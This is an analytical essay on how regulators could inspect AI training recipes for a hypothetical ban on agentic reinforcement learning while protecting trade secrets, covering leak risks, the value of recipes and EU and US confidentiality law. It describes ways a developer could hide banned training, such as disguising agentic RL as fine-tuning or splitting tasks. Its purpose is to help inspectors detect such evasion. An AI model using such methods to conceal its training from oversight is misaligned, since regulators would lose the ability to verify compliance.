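# Protecting proprietary training recipes during compliance inspection

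## What an inspector must check and what a developer wants to keep secret

A training recipe is the full description of how a developer made an AI model: its architecture, its data, the order of the training stages, the numerical settings, and the tasks and scores that shaped its behaviour. Some proposals for governing AI would restrict the kinds of training developers may do. Inspectors, whether public officials or private assessors, would then have to examine recipes, or parts of them, to check whether developers comply.

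Developers have reason to resist disclosing their training recipes because much of a recipe counts as a trade secret, meaning information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Governments may also regard some recipes as sensitive. The practical problem is to let an inspector reach a sound verdict while revealing as little of the recipe as possible. How difficult this is depends on which parts of the recipe determine the verdict.

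### How a training run proceeds

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer's software feeds the network a very large body of text and code and adjusts the weights so that it better predicts what comes next. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate worked examples, such as a programmer's request paired with a good reply. In preference tuning, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the software adjusts the weights so that the model gives more of the kind of answer they prefer.

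The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model's outputs are scored and the software adjusts the model to score higher. In the simplest form, each problem has one checkable answer. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the loop, in which the model samples several candidate solutions to a problem, a program compares each with a reference answer, and the update moves the model towards the ones that pass.

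In agentic RL, a model takes many actions in a row, usually with tools, and is rewarded for the outcome. It acts in an environment, which can be simulated or real, and one recorded attempt at a task is called a rollout. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a model trained this way to gain administrator rights on Linux machines. After supervised fine-tuning, the model works through rollouts of up to 20 rounds of tool use, and its reward depends on whether the environment confirms success at the end of each rollout.

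Training stages overlap. Developers often use RL for preference tuning, so a flat ban on RL would also prohibit the stage that makes a model polite and helpful.

### A fictional developer and its rule

Suppose a company, Brackwater, sells a coding assistant in a country that wants AI tools but no autonomous general agents. The law there permits pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL on single-answer problems, but bans agentic RL.

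Published work already gives reasons for drawing such a line. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that training an agent to maximise long-term reward easily gives it goals its developers did not intend, and proposes research on capable systems that are non-agentic by design. It raises similar concerns about training models to imitate humans, because humans are agents themselves. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* draws a line close to Brackwater's. Its author accepts language modelling, and also RL that makes a model more helpful or better aligned, as long as the RL does not dramatically increase the model's capabilities.

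The rule would limit how good agents are, but it would not stop people from building them. *Mind The Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) points out that a large model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older one becomes highly agentic once somebody puts it in a loop with write access to a database. Brackwater's customers could do that with a lawful assistant. The resulting agent would probably be clumsier, because models need more than supervised examples to call tools reliably, according to *agentic RL*, an online primer. If *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is right that pure tools will be less capable and less valuable than agents, the rule would also tempt developers to cheat, so an inspector could hardly rely on Brackwater's word that it had complied.

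The rule is a proposal, and no jurisdiction appears to have enacted one like it. Its key term, "agentic AI", has no settled legal meaning. Osmond and Jego surveyed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted binding definition. The EU AI Act covers agents under its general definition of an AI system.

The most similar bills in the United States Congress use other criteria. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they introduced in September 2026, defines the forbidden systems by what they can do, such as matching human cognition across a broad range of tasks, and names no training method. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also outlaws any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. The Standard's *Democrat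 calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* adds that the House version would pause all training and fine-tuning of systems above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. Both versions were still in committee when that article appeared, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports on a separate plan by Representative Ro Khanna that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

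Researchers' proposals also mostly measure something other than training method. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) would cap a system's measured agency, and Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, would regulate agents by how autonomously they operate. The closest thing to a rule on method is an example Shavit (2023) gives in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, under which a model that has had more than a set amount of RL for code generation may not be trained past a set score on chosen benchmarks.

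The drafters of Brackwater's rule would have to define where a single answer ends. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a recipe for a small coding model, shows why. In some of its tasks, the model solves a problem with no tools, which the rule allows. In others, it works on a copy of a whole software repository with a full set of coding tools, which the rule forbids. A third type of task falls in between because it gives the model exactly one tool, which runs code. If the model can run a draft, read the error message and try again, it is already acting in steps. This section assumes a strict reading of Brackwater's rule, under which the model writes one output of any length and receives no feedback before it is scored. The grader may still run the submitted code.

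Lawful RL computes the score as *r = f(x, y)*, where *x* is the problem and *y* is the model's single output. Banned RL computes it as *r = f(x, y₁, o₁, y₂, o₂, …, yₙ)*, where each *y* is an action, each *o* is what the environment returns after it, and *n* is greater than one.

### The recipe field by field

The inspector only needs to find out whether any stage of Brackwater's training rewarded the model for the outcome of a series of its own actions. The table shows how each part of a training recipe relates to that question. The last column is partly a judgement, because developers do not publish lists of what they keep secret.

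| Part of the recipe | Does the check need it? | Do developers guard it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Hardly | Yes |
| Data mix | Only the origin of some examples | Yes |
| Optimiser settings | Hardly | Yes |
| Stage list | Yes | In part |
| Environments | Yes | Closely |
| Reward functions | Yes | Closely |
| Rollout length | Yes, though it can mislead | In part |
| Compute | As a cross-check | In part |

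There is decent evidence for the general pattern of secrecy. Shavit says a monitoring system must not leak weights, training data or hyperparameters (the numerical settings of a run). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) refers to models, data and code. Environments and reward functions consist of data and code, so those terms cover them even where they aren't mentioned separately.

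Architecture is the clearest example of a secret that the inspector does not need to check. The number and arrangement of a network's layers might interest a rival, but they don't show which kind of RL was used, because the same network can go through either. Much the same is true of optimiser settings, such as how far each update moves the weights.

Some verification methods repeat part of the training run to check the developer's account, which requires the full training recipe. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a protocol that rechecks randomly chosen training steps, starting from a public specification of the architecture, the loss function (the formula for the error that training reduces), the optimiser and the update rule. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing training that a customer has outsourced, also needs the data, the batch schedule and even the source of randomness.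 An inspector who checks Brackwater this way therefore needs fields that the rule itself does not cover, and somebody has to find a way to use those fields without reading them.

The data mix, such as whether Brackwater pre-trained on more Python than Java, is mostly irrelevant to the rule, but an inspector needs to know where the fine-tuning examples came from. Brackwater could let an earlier model attempt thousands of long repository tasks, keep the successful attempts, and train the new model on them in a stage labelled supervised fine-tuning. The effect would come close to agentic RL, and the label would hide it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that California already requires developers to disclose summaries of their training data, and that a federal draft bill would override that law. Such a summary would probably be too coarse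 to show that the examples came from an earlier model.

The inspector needs the stage list because it shows which stages used RL. Shavit suggests that a verifier could establish the fraction of training steps spent on RL, which would be enough to check compliance with a total ban on RL. Some of Brackwater's RL is lawful, however, so the fraction reveals little about its compliance, and the inspector has to look inside the stage.

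The inspector needs to see both the environments and the reward functions, since either can look innocent alone. An environment for a coding model consists of a repository, a set of tools, a task and usually some tests, and the inspector can see directly from it whether the model acts once or many times. The reward function is the program that turns a rollout into a score. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, the graders receive the model's output and some privileged material but never the steps that led to that output, so a grader for a long repository task can look just like a grader for a single answer.

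Limiting each rollout to one output would not reliably prevent agentic RL, because a developer can split a long task into single-output problems. Suppose Brackwater cuts a thirty-step repair job into thirty "problems", each of which shows the model the work so far and asks for the next action. Every log entry now has one output, but the program scores each output by whether the whole repair worked in the end. This is agentic RL, though the logs look like those of single-answer RL. An inspector can detect it only from the reward function, which makes each output's score depend on actions that came after it.

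These are also the fields Brackwater least wants to show. The environments record which tasks its engineers thought worth practising, how hard they made them and how they kept the model from cheating on the tests. A rival that obtained the environments could train its own model in them the next day. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* notes that the training problems can be confidential even in single-answer RL.

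An inspector can use compute, the total amount of calculation, to check whether a developer's declaration is complete. Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that declared uses of computing power comply and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. If Brackwater's declared stages account for only four fifths of its chip time, the missing fifth could be an agentic stage that it left off the list. Developers do not reliably publish their total compute either, and Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some well-known models.

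Redaction, the removal of confidential passages before others see a document, therefore works only for secrets the inspector doesn't need to see. Brackwater can black out its architecture without withholding evidence, but blacking out the environments and rewards would remove everything the inspector needs to check.

### Where a secret can leak

A secret can leak to the inspector, who learns it by doing the job. A rival can then get it from the inspector if she changes employer, talks carelessly or has her laptop stolen. It can also leak to the public through the report. A published finding that Brackwater's RL "used 4,000 single-answer problems drawn from database migrations" clears the company, but competitors can learn from it what to build.

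A precaution against one of these channels may do nothing about another. Careful editing of the report does not change what the inspector knows, and she will still remember it even if a confidentiality agreement forbids her to share it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) contrasts people, who recall what they see, with software, which can be written to retain only what the job requires. A law can also expose a great deal through the first channel. Senate bill S. 2938, as summarized by CongressDocket, would require developers to hand over code, training data, weights and details of training and architecture on request. Even advocates of strict verification count leakage among its drawbacks, as Scher and colleagues do for their treaty.

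How much a leak matters also depends on whose secret it is. Harack writes that companies fear competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage, while states fear other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. Brackwater's ordinary environments are commercial secrets, so the company may choose to show them, and a court can try to put a price on the damage if they leak. If Brackwater also trained a version of its assistant on classified defence software, those environments would hold state secrets. The company would have no right to disclose them, and money would do little to remedy a leak. The likely thief would also be a foreign intelligence service rather than a competitor.

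### Three technical ideas

Cryptography and hardware offer some ways to check a recipe without reading all of it.

A commitment is a short published code that lets others detect any later change to a hidden document. Brackwater could publish a commitment to its stage list when training begins and show the list to an inspector a year later. The inspector could use the code to confirm that the list had not changed, but not that it was true.

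A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. An inspector's program could examine Brackwater's reward functions inside an enclave and release only a verdict. Chip makers already sell this technology as "confidential computing". Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but unproven against a great power that tries hard to break it.

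A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes one for fine-tuning that lets a checker confirm the run followed a stated policy without seeing the training examples or the individual weight updates. For Brackwater, the policy would have to define what counts as a single answer in terms a machine can test.

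## How much a training recipe is worth to a competitor

A developer facing inspection can argue that once an outsider has seen its recipe, rivals will soon have it too, and the developer will lose its lead. If that is right, even expensive protections are worth buying. If a leak would do little harm, an ordinary confidentiality agreement may be enough.

### A rough estimate

The expected loss from an inspection can be written as

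*L = p × m × v × s*

where *p* is the chance that the inspection causes a leak, *m* is the number of months of lead the developer would lose, *v* is its profit from each month of lead, and *s* is the share of the leaked detail that rivals do not already have. Only leaks that would not have happened anyway count towards *p*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inspection of Brackwater carries a 2% chance of a leak. If all of the leaked detail were new to its rivals, the company would lose four months of lead, each worth $50 million in profit, but only half of it would be new. The expected loss is 0.02 × 4 × $50 million × 0.5, or $2 million. If the leak happened, the loss would be $100 million.

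The factors are multiplied, so doubling any of them doubles the result. The factor with the widest plausible range therefore affects the result most. The ranges below are also invented.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Expected loss with the other factors at the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | $0.1 million to $20 million |
| Months of lead lost | 1 | 4 | 8 | $0.5 million to $4 million |
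| Profit per month of lead | $20 million | $50 million | $100 million | $0.8 million to $4 million |
| Share new to rivals | 10% | 50% | 90% | $0.4 million to $3.6 million |

The chance of a leak is the most uncertain factor in the expected loss, because there is no record of past recipe inspections to estimate it from. It is also the factor that inspection design can change most. A 2% chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $2 million, but a small company might pay far more than that for protection, because losing $100 million could bankrupt it.

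Published evidence is more helpful on the months of lead and on how much rivals already know.

### What a better recipe saves

Researchers usually measure progress in training methods by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then models capability as *C = k* log *F + b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data.

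The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in a family share a recipe. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With *k* at 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year. But the three families gave very different values of *k*, so estimates of this yearly factor range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

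The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It draws trend lines through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. The compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 16 or 60 per year, depending on how the author combines the lines. He expects a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. This method measures how little compute later developers need to reach a capability level that already exists, which is close to what a competitor of Brackwater's would want to know.

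An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cites published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He warns that none of the estimates fully captures improvements from the stages after pre-training. Those stages include RL, so the estimates are least reliable for the environments and rewards that an inspector most needs to see.

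The yearly factor gives a rough estimate of what a leak would save a rival. If a rival is four months behind and the whole gap is due to the recipe, the leak divides its compute needs by the cube root of the yearly factor. That is 1.8 at Ho and colleagues' central estimate and 3.9 at MIRI's highest, so the rival would save between about 45% and 75% of the compute for one training run. But the same rapid progress also makes the recipe outdated. At six-fold yearly progress, a developer using a year-old recipe needs six times as much compute as one using a current recipe.

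Much of the historical gain also came from ideas that are now public. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without particular improvements. They attributed 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two published changes: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of data.

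Most of the other changes they tested saved less than a factor of two each. Together the changes saved a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their individual savings would have predicted 21.7. A rival that stole a list of ten small tricks might therefore gain less than the list suggests. The Epoch AI essay cautions that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The study also leaves out most improvements in data, which the essay considers a major source of progress.

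Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for company secrets more directly by comparing 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After accounting for compute and release date, 14–18% of the overall difference in benchmark scores remained attributable to the company. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

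Secrets mattered more for small models, where some companies needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result. If Brackwater's selling point is a small, cheap model, its recipe may be worth more to a rival than a giant model's recipe. The company effect also includes things that a leaked document would not transfer, such as good engineers. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, so their study does not show how valuable RL secrets are. They also had to rely on outside estimates of compute for many large closed models.

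The pay AI companies offer to rivals' staff is indirect evidence that know-how is valuable. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An employer offering that much is buying talent and future work as well as knowledge of a rival's methods, so the figure does not show what a written recipe would sell for.

### What the court cases show

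In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former xAI employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information when they moved to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, she found that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced the theft or that the employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs.

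xAI tried again with an amended complaint, focused on an engineer named Xuechen Li. On 15 June Lin dismissed that too, this time with prejudice, which means xAI cannot refile it. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports, she held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI had earlier sued a former employee separately, according to Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, and the ruling for OpenAI did not decide that case.

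The rulings were based on OpenAI's conduct, so they provide little evidence of what the secrets were worth. But they show how hard it can be to hold a competitor responsible after an employee leaves. Brackwater could not count on recovering its losses from whoever benefited from a leak, and a claim against the state that sent the inspector would raise different legal questions.

Prosecutors said Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account while pursuing business in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge as saying the evidence could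 not prove Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him.

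Ding's files covered Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. These were secrets about building the machines, not about training models on them. The case is good evidence that an insider with ordinary access can remove large amounts of material, but it doesn't show how much a training recipe is worth.

### How quickly rivals catch up anyway

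The most a developer can lose from a leak is the time its rivals would otherwise have needed to catch up. One way to estimate that time is to measure how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. They measured it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks with the same method Ho and colleagues used. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

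Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap between open and closed models at three months, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The gap can be longer on particular skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. On commercial work the gap may be small, since *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

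These figures suggest that four months is a reasonable middle value for Brackwater's lead and that several years is implausible. However, a weaker rival might need much longer than four months to catch up without help, so a leak could save it more time if it had the resources to use what it learned. Open models also catch up partly by learning from closed ones, and closed developers could make that harder. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the related point that leading firms may slow everyone else down by keeping some innovations from spreading. If they succeed, each secret they keep becomes more valuable.

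Reasoning models show how little a competitor may need to know to match a model's abilities. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024 without publishing its recipe. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, along with a paper explaining its training stages and rewards. The rewards for reasoning problems were mostly simple checks that an answer was correct and in the right format.

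Within a week of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reported that they had reproduced its central effect in a small model playing a number game, for less than $30 of computing. DeepSeek's description of the training stages and rewards was enough to spread the idea within days, but the company had not released its training data or code. That made reproducing all of R1 harder, and Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild the missing pieces.

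Competitors can also learn from the product through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the compute that went into training the teacher. A rival could buy access to Brackwater's assistant, give it thousands of programming problems and train on the solutions. Brackwater could ban this in its terms of service and look for suspicious accounts, but it couldn't stop providing solutions altogether, because selling them is its business.

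Staff who change jobs take knowledge with them even if they leave every file behind, and an inspector who later joined a competitor would add to this problem. An engineer may remember which experiments failed, which a final recipe often omits. Brackwater presumably already tolerates some of this risk whenever someone resigns. The extra risk from one supervised inspector should therefore be weighed against the existing risk from dozens or hundreds of employees with daily access.

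### What a rival needs besides the recipe

A rival needs enough compute to run a leaked recipe. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, both recent open models. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training DeepSeek-V3.2 would take roughly 4,000 chips running for a month. That covers only the recorded training compute, and a developer also needs chips for experiments and failed attempts.

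The largest closed models take far more computation to train. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, although it labels both estimates speculative. Even with a perfect copy of the recipe, a company with 4,000 chips would need well over a year to repeat the GPT-5 run. Only a few companies could therefore exploit such a leak quickly, and most of them have strong research teams of their own.

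Some recipes may be worth little to a small rival, even one that can afford a scaled-down version. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with compute. A review by University of Chicago researchers, described by Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme model in which better algorithms help only if the developer has enough compute to use them. In that model, a firm already limited by its chips would gain nothing from a better recipe.

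The same paper offers another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Developers were scaling up, which may be why they found methods that work best at large scale. If so, researchers with less compute might have looked for different methods, and a recipe for a small model could still contain secrets that a small rival can use. That would fit the large efficiency differences Mertens and colleagues found among small models.

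Data is the other requirement. According to the Epoch AI essay, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including RL environments. If an inspector tells a rival from memory that Brackwater trained on database migrations, the rival still has to collect the repositories, write the tests and fix the tasks that a model can solve by cheating. If the rival gets a copy of the environment files, it can skip most of that work. How much of a leak is new to rivals therefore depends heavily on whether it contains files or only what someone remembers.

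### How long each secret stays valuable

No study appears to have measured how quickly each part of a recipe loses its value, so the lifetimes in this table are judgements based on how developers use each part and how easily rivals can find substitutes.

| Part of the recipe | Likely useful life | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Months to a year | Published designs offer close substitutes |
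| Data mix | A year or more | Good data remains useful for the next model |
| Optimiser settings | Months | They suit a particular architecture and scale |
| Stage list | Months | Rivals can copy the general order from published recipes |
| Environments | A year or more | Developers can reuse them until models solve them reliably |
| Reward functions | A year or more | Checks against cheating can carry over to later models |
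| Rollout length | Months | Developers lengthen tasks as models improve |
| Compute | Months | The next training run soon replaces the figure |

A law could reduce the cost of leaks by letting developers delay inspection. If Brackwater's stage list gives it a four-month lead and the inspector sees the list three months after release, a leak can take away only the last month of that lead. The expected loss in the earlier example would fall from $2 million to $0.5 million. For an environment library that a rival would need 18 months to match, the same delay would remove only a sixth of the loss.

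Delay therefore does little to protect the environments and reward functions, which an inspector must examine to find agentic RL. It also weakens the rule, because Brackwater could sell a forbidden agent for three months before anybody checked how it had trained the model, and customers might have copied or built on it by then. Publishing a commitment at the start of training would prevent Brackwater from changing its records unnoticed during the wait, but it would not undo the harm.

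Delaying the public report makes more sense. The inspector could examine the environments before release and publish only her verdict, then publish the details a year later, when competitors would have less use for them. She would still know the secrets in the meantime, so Brackwater would have to trust her or limit what she could see.

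## Legal protection for secrets handed to a regulator

A law can let an inspector read an entire secret and then restrict what she and her employer may do with it. Regulators of drugs and pesticides have long worked this way. The approach is cheap and gives the inspector everything she needs, but it leaves a copy of the secret in government files. The secret's safety then depends on who else can lawfully obtain that copy and on the penalties for leaking it.

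Brackwater's list of RL environments gives the task, tools, tests and reward function for each one. An inspector checking a ban on agentic RL would need the whole list, and the law protecting it would depend on which government she worked for.

### Submitting the list in the European Union

Suppose the European Union adopted Brackwater's rule and enforced it through the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The Act does not ban agentic RL, but it already has procedures for obtaining secrets from developers. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including an account of the training process, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. Article 55 adds duties for the most powerful models, such as assessing large-scale risks and reporting serious incidents. Article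 78's confidentiality rules cover anything the authorities obtain under either article, including trade secrets.

The standard documentation covers training methods and design choices but doesn't mention environments, so Brackwater might leave out its list of them. The Commission could then request the list under Article 91, which covers any additional information needed to assess compliance. It would have to state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wanted and set a deadline. The AI Office could evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers were insufficient or if it was investigating a large-scale risk. The evaluation can extend to source code, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry it out.

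Article 78 of the AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify products and anyone else involved in applying the Act, so an appointed expert has the same duty as an official. The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 78*, lists source code among the protected secrets, and that would cover the programs that compute Brackwater's rewards. The article makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. An employee who exposed a hidden agentic stage might be able to rely on this exception.

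Article 78 also limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and requires them to secure the data and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission could easily justify asking for Brackwater's environments and reward functions, but the optimiser settings would be harder to justify unless it planned to repeat part of the training run.

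The provision lets authorities request only what is "strictly necessary", but the Act never defines the term, so Brackwater could offer a summary of its environments and claim that the full list was unnecessary. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) also points to the missing definition and argues that the provision sets too high a bar for regulators, but it wrongly applies "strictly necessary" to what authorities later disclose.

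Under Article 74 of the Act, national authorities inspecting a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, can see its source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have already exhausted checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found those checks insufficient. Article 92 sets no separate test like this for the source code of general-purpose models.

Refusing to cooperate could be expensive. The Commission has been able to enforce its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. With a turnover of €1 billion, Brackwater would risk a fine of up to €30 million to avoid an inspection with an expected cost of $2 million, based on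 the invented figures used earlier.

The Commission soon began using these powers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia for information about safety, security and how they train their models. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026). Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them.

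The title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* indicates how few officials work on AI safety. The office may need outside experts to assess something as specialised as a library of RL environments, which would mean more people see it.

A rival based in the EU could also ask the Commission for the list under a 2001 regulation on public access to documents. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection, unless an overriding public interest requires release. It must consult the company unless it is clear whether the list should be released. Brackwater would have a strong case for secrecy, though a court could review the Commission's decision.

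### A public-records request in the United States

No US federal agency appears to have a general power to demand training recipes, so suppose Congress gave an agency that power and the agency obtained Brackwater's list. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone, including a rival, can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and also privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person.

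For decades, many courts treated information that companies were forced to submit as confidential only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received through the food-stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy, but did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Three justices would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business from release.

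Brackwater's list would probably qualify if the company restricted access to it and the agency promised confidentiality. If the company had published some of the environments in a research paper, it could not credibly call those parts secret. The agency would have to release any non-exempt material that it could reasonably separate from the rest. Before releasing disputed material, it would normally have to notify Brackwater and give the company a chance to object.

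FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but don't require it, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal officers and employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority. A federal appeals court later held that this statute covers at least everything Exemption 4 covers, so an agency that finds Brackwater's list exempt generally may not publish it. Brackwater couldn't sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, but it could ask a court to set aside a decision to release the list.

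### When disclosure becomes a taking

Congress could change those rules and order the agency to publish the list. Brackwater could then invoke the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides approved. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it objected to a law that let the agency disclose the data and use them when assessing rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets that state law recognises as property. Whether disclosure amounted to a taking depended largely on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each set of data.

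| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No specific guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Limited protection, with health and safety data open to disclosure | No |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell. For data submitted in the middle period, the Court did not block disclosure, because Monsanto could claim compensation from the government afterwards.

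If a regulator read Brackwater's list and kept it confidential, it would probably not have taken anything, since the company's rivals would still lack the information. If it promised confidentiality and then published the list, it might owe compensation. Brackwater would have a weaker claim if the law had stated from the start that lists would become public. Promising secrecy therefore limits future governments, which may have to pay to publish what companies submitted under the old terms.

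The 1978 pesticide law generally protected manufacturing processes but allowed disclosure of safety data. Legislators could not easily apply that distinction to AI, because Brackwater's environments are both part of its manufacturing process and the evidence that it complied.

A closer parallel is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish the lists if this could benefit public health. A federal appeals court found that the disclosure provisions took the companies' trade secrets without compensation. The decision shows that a state cannot always impose disclosure simply by making it a condition of selling a product.

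xAI is now making a similar argument about training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets on 12 topics, including their sources, size and purpose. xAI sued in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act*, the company objects to revealing how many data points it uses, which types it selects and how they serve the model's purpose. It also objects to naming sources more specific than the internet as a whole.

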